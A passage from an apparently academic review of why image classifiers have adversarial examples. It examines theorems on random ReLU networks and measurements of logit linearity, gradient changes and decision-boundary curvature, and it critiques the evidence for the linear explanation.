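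For a typical input, a perturbation much smaller than the first-order prediction therefore can't change the sign of the output. The same holds for the maximum norm, where the necessary change to each pixel is of order 1/√n, again up to a factor of √ln(eL). Random networks of this kind do not have the densely scattered pockets of adversarial examples that Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013, at least not closer to typical inputs than the adversarial examples that linearity explains. The result requires the layer width to grow at least as fast as nL⁶.

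### What changes with depth

The theorems assume that the number of layers stays fixed while the other dimensions grow. Some limit on depth is necessary, because Bartlett and colleagues proved that a random ReLU network with at least n³ suitably wide layers, where n is the input dimension, is almost constant. With probability at least 0.9, its output has the same sign for every input, so it has no adversarial examples. For a CIFAR image, n³ is about 29 billion layers.

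The reason is that each random ReLU layer makes different inputs more alike. If the angle between two inputs is θ, the cosine of the angle between their images after one wide layer is about

sin θ/π + (1 − θ/π) cos θ.

Two perpendicular inputs are about 71° apart after one layer and 60° after two. After enough layers, all inputs point in almost the same direction. Nobody has proved how sensitivity changes for depths between a few layers and n³ layers.

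Montanari and Wu point out that a network is of little use as a classifier if it gives every input the same answer. If inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere and each answer covers a fixed share of it, nearly every input lies close to the boundary, whatever the classifier. This follows from the geometry of the sphere and does not require the network to be linear, but it does not explain why a single gradient step finds the boundary. Montanari and Wu expect deep random networks to become rougher as layers are added, so adversarial examples would still exist but might be harder to find in one step.

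When every classifier for a task has adversarial examples, their existence alone is no evidence for the linear explanation. Daniely and Schacham also consider results that hold for every classifier less interesting than results about particular networks, because people recognise the same pictures without being fooled. A theory of adversarial examples should therefore apply to tasks for which some robust classifier exists.

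### Networks after training

All of these proofs assume random, independent weights. Training makes the weights depend on the data and on each other, and Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. The theorems that come closest to answering this question are about two-layer networks trained on simplified data.

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023), by Melamed and colleagues, considers training inputs that all lie in a linear subspace with s dimensions, where s is less than n. Each step of gradient descent changes a first-layer weight vector wᵢ by a weighted sum of training inputs, which also lies in the subspace. The part of wᵢ perpendicular to the subspace therefore keeps its random initial value throughout training.

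These leftover weights have no effect on any input from the subspace, so they don't affect test accuracy, but an attacker can move an input out of the subspace. With the random initial weights used above and fixed output weights, the gradient perpendicular to the subspace has length about √(p(1 − s/n)), where p is the share of hidden units that are active. If half the units are active and the data fill a tenth of the dimensions, this length is 0.67, almost as large as the whole gradient before training. The earlier calculation about enlarged images is a special case, because images made of copied pixels also lie in a subspace.

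Whether the perturbation is small also depends on how far training has raised the output. An output of 5 divided by a gradient length of 0.67 gives a distance of 7.5, which is 13% of the length of a CIFAR-sized input but 1.9% of the length of an ImageNet-sized one. The calculation also suggests using smaller initial weights, which leave a smaller gradient outside the subspace, and a penalty on squared weights, which gradually removes the rest because fitting the training inputs does not restore it. Real photographs do not lie exactly in a linear subspace, but they vary very little in many directions, so training has little influence on the weights in those directions.

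A second line of work studies which of the many networks that fit the training data gradient descent tends to find. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) summarise the main theorem in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*. Once a two-layer ReLU network fits its training data well enough, gradient flow moves its weights towards a direction that satisfies the optimality conditions for the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every training input a score of at least 1 for its correct class.

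Small weights do not guarantee a large distance to the boundary. According to Montanari and Wu's summary, Vardi and colleagues proved in 2022 that two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow are non-robust if they classify all N training inputs correctly and N is at most about √n. A simplified case without bias terms shows how this can happen. It has 50 training inputs with n = 3,072, all of length √n and perpendicular to each other, with 25 in each class. One solution that satisfies the optimality conditions has just two hidden units, one for each class, which add up the input's overlap with all the training inputs of that class. An attacker can lower the score of a class A input by subtracting a little of every class A training input and adding a little of every class B training input, because the effects of these small changes add up. A perturbation of length √(n/N), about 7.8, is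 enough to bring the score of any class A training input to zero.

A more robust network for the same data gives each training input its own hidden unit, with a bias that keeps the unit at zero until the overlap reaches half its full value. No perturbation shorter than √n/2, about 27.7, can change this network's classification of a training input. But the squares of its weights and biases add up to about 100, compared with 0.36 for the two-unit network, so a preference for small weights favors the less robust network here.

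The condition on N allows only about 55 training inputs of CIFAR's size and 388 of ImageNet's, whereas the actual training sets contain 50,000 and more than a million pictures. The bias toward small weights also does not always lead to fragile networks. Smorodinsky and colleagues cite a result by Min and Vidal that gradient flow finds robust networks when the data form clusters and the network uses a polynomial version of the ReLU.

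Even when the preferred network is robust, training may take too long to reach it. Smorodinsky and colleagues analysed a network with two hidden ReLUs and a single input number, trained to separate −1 from +1. The most robust boundary is at zero, and gradient descent approaches it, but for almost all initial weights the remaining distance shrinks only as 1/ln t after t steps. Halving that distance means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Because the network has only one input, the result doesn't cover high-dimensional inputs or show how linear a large network's response is.

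No theorem here shows that the gradient of a deep network trained on photographs stays roughly constant between an input and its nearest adversarial examples. The results on random networks make this plausible for the part of the weights that training leaves unchanged, but they don't establish how large that part is in practice.

### Far from the data

In 2019, Hein and colleagues proved that every ReLU network, whatever its depth or training, is exactly affine beyond some point along any ray in input space. A ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, each of them convex, so a ray that leaves a region never returns to it and must eventually enter one that it never leaves. Every logit then changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes tie for the fastest growth, the softmax probability of one class approaches 100%, even though the input no longer resembles anything in the training data.

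This final region usually begins far beyond any real image. In a random network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units and no biases, the last unit typically switches at a distance of about 300 times the input's norm. Pixel values have a fixed range, so no image can be that far from another. The theorem still matters when reading a plot of logits against a very wide range of ε, because the outermost parts of the plot must be straight for any ReLU network, even one whose logits bend sharply at the distances where adversarial examples occur.

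## Class scores traced along a growing perturbation

The theorems do not determine how a network trained on photographs responds at the distances where its predicted label changes, but anyone with access to the network can measure this. The most direct way is to move a picture in small steps along a fixed direction and record every logit at each step. If the response is linear, each logit plotted against the distance moved, ε, is a straight line, and the label changes where another class's line crosses that of the correct class.

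### The 2014 response plot

Goodfellow and colleagues published a plot of this kind for a maxout network trained on MNIST. They moved one image of a 4 along and against its FGSM direction until it no longer resembled a digit. They described the ten logits as "conspicuously piecewise linear" in ε. The network gave the correct label only in a narrow range around ε = 0. Further out it gave wrong labels over long unbroken ranges, and the logits became more and more extreme.

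Part of this result follows from the architecture. The logits of any maxout network, like those of a ReLU network, are piecewise linear along any line through input space, and the outermost stretches must be straight. The plot is informative because the straight stretches are long enough to see, which means the slope does not change sharply at short intervals. But the plot covers only one image and one network, and it does not measure how far the logits depart from the first-order prediction.

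The unbroken ranges of wrong labels are good evidence against small, scattered pockets of errors, at least along this direction, because the label would switch between right and wrong many times along a line through such pockets. They are weaker evidence for linearity, since class scores that curve noticeably can also give wrong labels over a long range.

### What a bend does to the threshold

Suppose the margin between two classes starts at 2 and initially falls by 0.5 per unit of distance t. The first-order prediction is 2 − 0.5t, which reaches zero, changing the label, at t = 4. If the true curve has an extra term of 0.02t², the label changes at t = 5 instead, and if the term is −0.02t², it changes at about t = 3.5. If the term is 0.05t², the label never changes along this direction, because the margin falls only to 0.75, at t = 5, and then rises again. The gradient at the original picture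 is the same in all four cases, so it cannot be used to predict that an attack will fail in the last one.

With the added 0.02t², the margin is negative from t = 5 to t = 20. The network therefore misclassifies the input over an unbroken range three times as long as the distance from t = 0 to t = 5, even though the margin curves throughout.

The same bend matters much less for a picture that starts close to the boundary. If the margin starts at 0.2 instead of 2, the predicted threshold is 0.4, and adding 0.05t² moves it only to about 0.417. In general, for a margin m, a slope of −s and a bend of ct², the relative error in the predicted threshold is roughly cm/s² when this is small, so it grows in proportion to the starting margin. In a ReLU network, slope changes that accumulate as many units switch on or off have a similar effect.

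### Predicting the threshold from the gradient

Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, compared such predictions with the true thresholds of trained networks. They used a Euclidean version of FGSM, which moves the input a distance ε along the loss gradient itself instead of along its signs. Let h be the list of logits, J the table of their derivatives with respect to the pixels, and δ the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. By the chain rule the loss gradient is Jδ, so to first order the step changes the logits to

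h(x′) ≈ h(x) + εΓ, where Γ = JᵀJδ / ‖Jδ‖₂.

The entry Γⱼ is the slope of logit j along the attack direction. If class 1 is the network's original answer and Δ₁ⱼ is the gap between its logit and that of class j, then class j overtakes it at

εⱼ = Δ₁ⱼ / (Γⱼ − Γ₁).

This is the margin to class j divided by the rate at which the attack shrinks it. The smallest positive εⱼ is the predicted threshold for the picture. In the example above, the threshold is 2/0.5 = 4.

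For a single training image, the true logits followed the predicted lines closely at small ε, and the top two crossed near the predicted point. Cubuk and colleagues also plotted the predicted threshold against the true one for every image in the MNIST test set. The predictions were close for images with small thresholds and more scattered for images with large ones. A moderate bend in each logit curve would produce this pattern, because the bend's relative effect grows with the margin. Cubuk and colleagues did not give a typical error, so the plot does not show at what distance the prediction stops being useful.

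They also tried a cruder prediction, replacing each picture's own slopes with the average slopes over the dataset. They considered only the runner-up class, because it became the top class in more than 95% of successful FGSM attacks with ε below 50 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The predicted threshold is then the picture's margin divided by a constant. It still correlated strongly with the true threshold, so differences in margin explain much of why some pictures are misclassified after smaller perturbations than others.

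### Why the error rate follows a power law

The thresholds of individual pictures determine how many pictures an attack of a given size ε can fool. Cubuk and colleagues measured this as the adversarial error, the accuracy on clean pictures minus the accuracy under attack. At small ε, the error grew as a power of ε in every network they tested. Doubling ε doubles the error if the exponent is 1 and quadruples it if the exponent is 2.

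| Networks and data | Attack | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet networks, ε below 0.2 | FGSM | 0.9–1.1 |
| Linear, fully connected and convolutional networks, MNIST | FGSM | 0.9–1.2 |
| 32-layer residual network, CIFAR-10, ε up to 1 | FGSM | 0.99 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST with shuffled labels | FGSM | 1.2 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | Euclidean FGSM | 1.1 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | PGD, 20 steps | 1.3 |
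| ImageNet networks | One step towards the least likely class | 1.8–2.2 |
| Networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 | One step towards the least likely class | 1.8–2.5 |

One would expect an exponent near 1 if some pictures have margins arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose 5% of pictures have margins spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an attack reduces margins by 0.5 per unit of ε. An attack of size 0.4 then makes the network misclassify the pictures with margins below 0.2, or 1% of the total, and an attack of size 0.8 doubles this to 2%. The calculation needs only a linear response and a density of margins that does not vanish at zero.

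Cubuk and colleagues derived the density of the gap between the largest and the j-th largest logit by treating the logits as independent draws from one distribution. For the gap to be a small Δ, the j − 2 logits ranked between the two must all fall inside it, and each does so with a probability proportional to Δ. The density is therefore proportional to Δ to the power j − 2. For the runner-up, j is 2, so the density tends to a constant as Δ shrinks. Logits are not independent, but the gaps that Cubuk and colleagues measured on trained networks still behaved this way for the runner-up. For lower-ranked classes, the exponents were positive and rose with j, as predicted, but they were often not whole numbers.

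They reported the higher exponents for the attack on the least likely class without deriving them. The network cannot be assigning most of the misclassified pictures to the least likely class, because the same formula would then give an exponent of j − 1, which is 9 for ten classes. The exponents may instead be higher because this attack doesn't use the true label. It works against whichever classes the network currently favours, whereas FGSM always works against the correct class. For a picture near the boundary, the favoured classes are the correct class and one wrong class, with almost equal probabilities, so which of the two loses more is largely a matter of chance. Some correctly classified pictures become misclassified while almost as many misclassified ones become correct, and the adversarial error reflects only the difference.

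For example, suppose 100 correctly classified pictures and 96 misclassified ones lie within reach of the boundary, and half of each group cross it. The network then classifies two fewer pictures correctly. Doubling ε doubles the total within reach, but correctly classified pictures make up a larger share further from the boundary, so the groups might be 204 and 188. If half of each group cross again, the network classifies eight fewer pictures correctly. This is four times the earlier loss, which corresponds to an exponent of 2. Cubuk and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the range they measured.

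At large ε the error levelled off. They suggested that a different mechanism takes over there, again without deriving it. Some levelling-off is unavoidable, because error cannot exceed 100%. The FGSM error on ImageNet was 10–25% at ε = 0.2, and if it kept growing in proportion to ε, it would reach 100% between ε = 0.8 and ε = 2. Bent curves would also make the error level off below 100%, because some margins would turn upwards before reaching zero, and a longer step in the same direction would never change those pictures' labels.

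The power law on ImageNet covers very small perturbations. On the 0–255 scale, an ε of 0.2 is a fifth of the smallest change an 8-bit image file can store and a twentieth of the usual ImageNet bound of 4. Results at this size do not carry over to larger perturbations. Networks that other researchers had trained on single-step adversarial examples were more robust than ordinary ones at larger ε, but gained little below 0.2. At ε = 0.2, the ordinarily trained NASNet-A had a lower error than two of the adversarially trained networks.

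### Whether small margins are the cause

Cubuk and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples come mainly from an "inherent uncertainty" in the networks' predictions, meaning that many pictures have small margins. They offered this as an alternative to explanations based on excessive linearity, overfitting or high-dimensional inputs. Their main argument was that the same power law appears in a linear model, in very deep networks, and in a network trained on shuffled labels, which leave no real pattern to learn.

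This argument does not rule out the linear explanation, because an exponent near 1 is consistent with different explanations. It appears whenever the thresholds of different pictures are spread smoothly down to zero, and any function with a gradient responds linearly at small enough ε. One network is more vulnerable than another because of the factor multiplying the power of ε, which is the density of small margins times the slope.

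A margin has no meaningful size by itself. As in a linear classifier, multiplying the final layer's weights and biases by a constant scales margins and slopes alike, so no threshold changes. A margin is small only relative to the slope, and the linear explanation is meant to account for large slopes. The derivation also assumes a linear response. Small margins explain which pictures an attack fools first, but not why a barely visible change can close a margin of typical size.

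Their experiment with larger margins supports the same conclusion. They added a penalty on the entropy of the output probabilities, which trains a network to be more certain of its answers. On MNIST this reduced the number of small margins and made the networks more resistant to attacks computed from their own weights. But it did not significantly improve resistance to attacks computed without access to those weights. If the penalty had moved the boundary away from the images, both kinds of attack should have become less effective. It may instead have made the network's gradients less useful for finding adversarial examples that still existed, which is called gradient masking.

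### Straight-line tests on photographs

MNIST digits are centred and similar in size, whereas the objects in ImageNet photographs can be anywhere. Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, tested linearity on ImageNet with three convolutional networks, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG. They first asked whether each network acts as a single linear classifier for all pictures. In that case, the change in the correct class's score when a perturbation δ is added to a picture x should equal the score of the perturbation alone:

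f(x + δ) − f(x) = f(δ).

The two sides turned out to be completely unrelated, so the networks are not linear over distances as large as the pictures themselves.

Luo and colleagues tested linearity near a picture by first finding the smallest perturbation that made the network fail, meaning that the correct class was no longer among the five highest-scoring ones. They drew a straight line from the score of the clean picture to the score at twice this perturbation, and measured how far the actual score at the halfway point was from the line. This error was orders of magnitude smaller than for the single linear classifier. At larger perturbations the score changed more slowly, which they attributed to more ReLUs outputting zero.

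This supports linearity near the picture, but the test is lenient. The single linear classifier fails so badly that even a substantially bent curve could do far better. In the earlier example with the added 0.02t², the label changes at t = 5, where the straight line from the start to t = 10 misses the true margin by 0.5, a quarter of the starting value. For a quadratic bend, the gradient prediction has an equally large error at the same point. A curve that bends one way before the halfway point and equally the other way after it would pass the test with no error.

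Luo and colleagues also tested which part of the picture matters. They computed a perturbation for the whole photograph, then kept only the part inside a hand-drawn box around the object, or only the part outside it. The part on the object lowered AlexNet's accuracy almost as much as the full perturbation did. Accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher with only the background part. They proposed that networks respond linearly to changes in regions containing an object they recognise, and may respond non-linearly elsewhere. They suggested this is because more ReLUs are active in the object regions, and an active ReLU passes changes on unaltered.

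The mask results rule out a single set of weights for all pictures, because with fixed weights a pixel's influence would not depend on where the object is. But they show where a perturbation has an effect, not where the response is linear. If the response to background changes were perfectly linear with a small slope, the results would look the same. Luo and colleagues left open how the networks respond in regions without a recognised object.

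Some evidence also comes from a network's intermediate units. Li, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Case Study*, moved retina photographs along the gradient of a network that grades diabetic eye disease. The estimated contributions of a few intermediate units to the output grew in proportion to the step length. They took this to confirm linearity, but also noticed units whose contributions stayed constant or moved in a different direction. The finding therefore applies to selected units and does not show how the logits respond.

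### Measurements from 2026

Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, repeated the straight-line test on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. In front of standard networks, they placed a fixed filter modelled on the electrical connections between light-sensitive cells in the eye. They increased the FGSM step size from 0 to the full pixel range in 1,000 increments, and measured the gap between the class score and a straight line ending at twice the threshold. They reported that the networks with the filter were more non-linear and more robust, which would fit the view that linearity causes vulnerability.

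This is hard to conclude from their measure. As printed, the formula takes the square root of the summed squared gaps without dividing by the number of steps. A network whose label changes later adds more steps to the sum, so it scores as more non-linear even if its curve has the same shape. The FGSM directions also came from gradients that ignored the filter. When Yue and colleagues let the gradients pass through it, the attacks succeeded and the added robustness disappeared. The curves may therefore have bent because the attack followed a poor direction.

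*Neural Expansion* (2026), a preprint, gives a more detailed measurement by comparing directions around the same image, using a fully connected MNIST network and 50 images. For each image, a singular value decomposition of the last hidden layer's derivatives gave perpendicular directions, ordered from most to least effect on that layer. The linear range was the largest distance at which the predicted first-order output vector and the true output vector still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, which allows an angle of up to about 18° between them.

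Before training, the linear range was between 0.2 and 0.4 in all directions. After 49 epochs, it was about 0.4 in the most sensitive directions and about 1.2 in the least sensitive. These distances are short compared with those at which labels change, although *Neural Expansion* describes the linear approximation as holding surprisingly well. In a similar network trained for 50 epochs, the average distance to a label change along such directions was about 11.5, almost ten times the longest linear range. Attacks follow the most sensitive directions, where the linear range is shortest. The preprint gives a typical Euclidean attack size of around 2 for such digits, about five times the 0.4 range in those directions. These comparisons assume that the linear range is a Euclidean distance, as the formula in the preprint's appendix implies.

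The cosine measure also makes it harder to compare directions and stages of training. Both vectors it compares include the output at the original image. In a direction that barely changes the output, both stay almost parallel to that original output, so even a prediction of no change would pass. Training usually makes the logits larger, so an error of the same size turns the vector by a smaller angle. The longer range after training may therefore partly reflect larger outputs rather than a straighter response.

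*Neural Expansion* also gives a version of the threshold formula that allows for a bend. If the linearisation error stays below δ along the path, the label cannot change before a distance of

(margin − δ) / slope,

where the slope is the sum of the absolute rates at which all the logits change. In the worked example with 0.02t² subtracted, the error at the true threshold of 3.5 is about 0.25. Using the rate of 0.5 at which the margin itself falls, the formula gives (2 − 0.25)/0.5 = 3.5. The guarantee is only useful if someone has measured or bounded δ, because the gradient does not reveal it.

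### One line through a large space

Even a perfectly straight curve shows the margin along only one line through the neighbourhood. Suppose the margin is 2 − 0.5t − 0.25tu, where t is the distance moved in the first direction and u is the distance moved in a second, perpendicular direction. At the original picture the gradient points entirely along t, and moving along t alone gives a straight line that reaches zero at t = 4. But the margin is also 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 at t = 2 and u = 2, which is only about 2.8 from the original picture. For the same reason, a curve that never reaches zero does not prove that a picture is safe.

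Class scores can also change quite differently along paths that do not follow the gradient. *Neural Expansion* traces straight paths from MNIST training images to test images of the same digit. When the network's label changed along the way, it often changed several times. These paths are much longer than a typical perturbation, so the result does not contradict the unbroken ranges that Goodfellow and colleagues found, but it does mean that we cannot assume such ranges in every direction.

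Testing more directions helps only if they include harmful ones, which random sampling can easily miss. *Neural Expansion* examined the surroundings of 100 paths along which a convolutional MNIST network kept the same label. At five points on each path, it moved the input in 20 random directions perpendicular to the path until the label changed. The median distance was 23.1, longer than the median path. But by the √n rule for linear classifiers, a random perturbation of a 784-pixel image has to be roughly 28 times as long to change the label as the shortest one that does. A label that survives a random perturbation of length 23 could therefore still change after a well-chosen one of length about 1.

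## Linear pieces, changing gradients and the curvature of the boundary

A plot of logits along a path shows how fast the scores change, but not how the network's whole gradient changes. A program can compute both exactly for a ReLU network, because the network is affine between the points where units switch on or off. Sotoudeh and Thakur built a method for this, ExactLine, and concluded from its results that the linear explanation is false. Their conclusion depends on what a change in the gradient implies for the score. Other studies have examined how flat the decision boundary is near ordinary images.

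### Splitting a path into exact pieces

ExactLine takes the straight line between two inputs and returns every point on it where the network's affine formula changes. It works through the network layer by layer. A layer of weighted sums adds no such points, because it maps a straight line to a straight line. At the first ReLU layer, the input to each unit changes at a constant rate along the line, so it crosses zero at most once. If that input goes from q at the start to r at the end, the crossing lies at the fraction

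−q / (r − q)

of the way along. ExactLine collects these fractions for all units, keeps those between 0 and 1, and sorts them. In the loan network described earlier, the two units' inputs go from −1 to 2 and from 4 to −2, which gives crossings at 1/3 and 2/3.

For the next layer, ExactLine repeats the procedure inside each piece, where the earlier layers are still affine. Suppose the loan network had a second layer with one ReLU that receives the approval score minus the premium. Between 1/3 and 2/3 of the way along the path, this difference rises from −2 to 1, so it crosses zero two thirds of the way through that piece, at 5/9 of the path. It crosses zero nowhere else, so the path now has four pieces instead of three.

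With l ReLU layers of d units each, the number of pieces could grow as fast as d to the power l. In practice, most units keep the same state along the whole line, and ExactLine often finishes within seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units. Large ImageNet networks took over an hour because of their max-pooling layers, which output the largest value in each small window.

An exact method can also find changes in a network's output that fall between sample points. Sotoudeh and Thakur applied ExactLine to a network that advises aircraft how to avoid a collision. They varied the distance of an approaching plane and found a stretch of "strong left" advice inside a range where the network otherwise advised "weak left". Sampling the same line at evenly spaced points missed it. The logit curves in the previous section also come from sampled points, so they could miss similarly narrow stretches.

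### How many pieces an attack crosses

For networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Sotoudeh and Thakur drew a line from each test image to an FGSM example that the network classified differently, and divided the number of linear pieces along the line by its length. They did the same for a random perturbation of equal size. The line from an image to its adversarial example had many pieces, whereas it would have had only one if both lay in the same linear region.

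The FGSM lines usually crossed more pieces than the random ones. On one of the two datasets, the median ratio of pieces crossed by the FGSM line to pieces crossed by the random line was 1.36 for normally trained networks, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76. So for about a quarter of the images, the FGSM line crossed no more pieces than the random line. The median was 1.22 for networks trained on PGD examples and 0.98 for networks trained with DiffAI, a method that aims for provable robustness. Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that adversarial examples lie in unusually non-linear directions.

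However, a nearly linear network would also have a ratio above one. A unit switches when its input reaches zero, and the inputs of active units change faster along the gradient than along a random direction, because the gradient is partly made of those units' weights. The random two-layer ReLU networks described earlier are close to linear at these distances. By calculation, when they have as many hidden units as pixels, a short step along the gradient crosses about 1.43 times as many pieces as a random step of the same length. With ten times as many hidden units, the ratio is about 1.05. The measured ratio of 1.36 is therefore not evidence that the adversarial direction is unusually non-linear.

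The number of pieces is also a poor guide to how much the function bends. In another experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur followed lines from a black image to CIFAR-10 test images in three convolutional networks. These lines crossed about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,000 pieces on average. They averaged the gradient over each line to find each pixel's contribution to the final score. For most images, averaging at most a few hundred evenly spaced gradients came within 5% of the exact answer, even in the network where lines crossed about 14,000 pieces.

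A line of the same length crossed up to five times fewer pieces in networks trained to be robust, and the difference was largest for DiffAI. Sotoudeh and Thakur took this to mean that such training makes networks more linear. They left open whether fewer pieces cause robustness, robustness causes fewer pieces, or a third factor causes both. Lower sensitivity could be that third factor. If training halves how fast every hidden unit's input changes with the pixels, a short line crosses roughly half as many pieces, and the scores also change more slowly. The network is then harder to fool because its slopes are smaller, as the linear explanation would predict.

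### A changing gradient can leave the slope unchanged

Sotoudeh and Thakur also tested the weaker condition that the gradient stays nearly the same along the line. They compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in every later piece on the FGSM line. The average difference, giving longer pieces more weight, was over 250%. They concluded that the first-order prediction is a poor approximation between an image and its adversarial example, and that their results falsify the fundamental assumption of the linear explanation.

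The results rule out the strict version of that assumption, that both inputs lie in one linear region. *Explaining and Harnessing* (2014) makes the looser claim that networks are "too linear to resist linear adversarial perturbation", and that claim depends more on the slope of the scores along the path than on the whole gradient.

Only the part of the gradient's change that points along the path affects that slope, so a 250% change can leave the slope as it was or reverse its sign. Suppose there are two pixels and the path runs along the first axis. If the gradient changes from (1, 0) to (1, 2.5), the slope stays at 1. An equally large change from (1, 0) to (−1.5, 0) makes the slope −1.5, so the score starts to move in the opposite direction.

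In high dimensions, a large change in the gradient will probably leave the slope along the path almost unchanged, unless something makes the gradient change along the path in particular. Take a CIFAR-sized input with 3,072 pixel values and a gradient that points in a random direction. The slope along the FGSM direction is the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, which is about 44 times its Euclidean length. Adding a second random vector, 2.5 times as long as the gradient, typically changes that slope by 2.5/44, or about 6%. A plot of the logit along the path would then look almost straight despite the large change in the gradient.

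The changes in a real network are probably not random in this way. FGSM chooses the direction in which the slope is steepest at the start, so later changes in the gradient are more likely to reduce the slope than to increase it. Consistent with this, Luo and colleagues found that scores change more slowly at larger perturbations. But a slope that varied by around 250% would be hard to reconcile with the nearly straight logit curves and accurate threshold predictions described in the previous section, at least for images with small margins. Those measurements come from other networks, so the comparison is indirect. ExactLine could measure how the slope varies in the networks Sotoudeh and Thakur studied, because the logits at the two ends of each piece give the exact slope there, but they reported the difference between whole gradients instead.

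It also matters which gradient Sotoudeh and Thakur compared. They describe the one at the original image as the gradient that FGSM uses, which is normally the gradient of the loss. The loss is computed from the softmax output, so its gradient changes length even when every logit is linear in the input. With two classes, the loss gradient is the margin's gradient multiplied by the probability of the wrong class. If the margin falls linearly from 2 to −2, this probability starts at 12% and averages 50% along the way. The loss gradient then differs from its starting value by about 320% on average, although its direction never changes. This objection does not apply if they used the gradient of the logits.

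They call the quantity a mean error but don't say how they combined the pixels. If they averaged a separate relative error for each pixel, pixels whose gradient starts close to zero could dominate the result.

A large change in the gradient would still matter for an attack that recomputes it, even if the slope along the original path hardly changes, because a closer adversarial example may lie to one side of the path. In the first two-pixel case, the score changes about 2.7 times as fast along the new gradient as it does if the attack continues along the first axis.

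### Maps of the boundary around an image

A two-dimensional map shows some of what lies beside the path. In 2016 Warde-Farley and Goodfellow published such maps, called church-window plots, for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Pal and Vidal (2020) reproduce them in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*. Each map is centred on a randomly chosen image. One axis is the direction of the Euclidean version of FGSM, and the other is a random direction perpendicular to it. The shade at each point shows which class the network predicts there. Pal and Vidal point out that the boundaries are approximately straight lines, and cite this as support for their assumption that a network is linear around each image.

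The maps would look much the same even if the boundary curved strongly in a few directions. At any point on a smooth boundary, the principal curvatures measure how much it bends in each of n − 1 perpendicular directions along it. A section in a random direction shows a weighted average of these curvatures, and the expected value of that average is their mean. If the boundary bends towards the image in some directions and away in others, the mean can be close to zero. A random second axis therefore tests whether the boundary is flat on average, and can easily miss the directions in which it bends most.

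Pal and Vidal's experiments also show a limit to their assumption. They trained a four-layer convolutional network to tell the digit 0 from the digit 1, then compared it with a linearised version, which replaces the network around each image with its first-order prediction. The Euclidean version of FGSM reduced the real network's accuracy from 99.9% to 63.0%, whereas the linearised version predicted a drop to 48.3%. So about 15% of the digits kept their label when the gradient predicted they would change.

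They also ran ten-step PGD with the same perturbation size. On a linear classifier, no attack can do better than a single step along the gradient, but PGD reduced the real network's accuracy further, to 47.7%. The linearised version still classified 85.6% of those PGD examples correctly, so PGD had moved well away from the original gradient to find them. Across all 45 pairs of digits, the linearised version's average accuracy was 53.3% on single-step examples and 71.9% on PGD examples. At this perturbation size, the response of these small networks was nonlinear enough to change the outcome of an attack.

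Pal and Vidal had argued that the assumption fails only near places where two or more flat parts of the boundary meet, and that these places have zero volume. The meeting places do have zero volume, but their argument applies only to images more than twice the perturbation size away from them. The region within that distance has a positive volume, and the PGD results suggest that many images lie in it.

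### What random noise says about curvature

Random noise provides another indirect test of how flat the boundary is. *Robustness of classifiers* extends the √n rule for random noise from linear classifiers to those with curved boundaries, provided the boundary does not bend too sharply.

It defines the curvature of the boundary between two classes using balls. For each point of the boundary, there is a largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there and lies entirely on that side. The curvature of the whole boundary is one divided by the smallest radius among all these balls. A flat boundary has curvature zero, and a boundary made of well-separated spheres of radius R has curvature 1/R.

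Suppose an n-dimensional image is at distance D from the boundary. A random perturbation of length D√n moves the image only about D towards the boundary, because nearly all of its length is parallel to the boundary. Over a parallel distance of D√n, a boundary with curvature κ bends away from a flat one by about κnD²/2, which is small compared with D only if κD is well below 2/n. The theorem in *Robustness of classifiers* requires κD to be at most 0.2/n divided by a constant greater than one, so for a CIFAR-sized input the radius of curvature must be more than 15,000 times the distance to the boundary.

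The √n rule and its extension to mixtures of random and worst-case noise closely match the behavior of deep image classifiers, and *Robustness of classifiers* takes this as a sign that their boundaries have little curvature. But the theorem shows only that low curvature is sufficient for the rule, so the rule can also hold without it. The paper's definition of curvature depends on the single sharpest bend anywhere on the boundary, while the effect of random noise depends on an average over many directions. The match is therefore good evidence that the boundary is nearly flat on average, but weak evidence about its sharpest bends.

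If a boundary is flat, the error rate under noise determines its distance D from the input. When Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel, its component towards the boundary also has standard deviation σ, whatever the number of pixels. The label changes when this component exceeds D, which has probability Φ(−D/σ), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 therefore means that D = 2.33 × 0.1, or about 0.23. For a CIFAR-sized input, the typical length of this noise is 5.5, about 24 times D.

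In 2019 Gilmer, Ford and colleagues argued that adversarial examples are a natural consequence of a classifier's errors under noise. If the boundary were flat, the error rate under noise would exactly determine the distance from the image to the boundary. A curved boundary can give the same error rate at a very different distance. For example, if the boundary were a sphere of radius 5.5 centred on the image, noise at σ = 0.1 would cause errors about half the time, but no perturbation shorter than 5.5 would change the label. Conversely, a thin spike of another class could reach almost to the image and cause hardly any errors under noise.

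### Fifty perpendicular directions

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the distance to the boundary in many directions chosen to keep that distance short. For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then the shortest one perpendicular to the first, then the shortest one perpendicular to both, and so on up to 50 perturbations. Each search minimised a combination of the perturbation's length and the inverse of the loss, while requiring that the label change and every pixel stay in its valid range. An optimiser cannot guarantee finding the shortest perturbation for a deep network, so the measured distances are upper limits on the true shortest distances.

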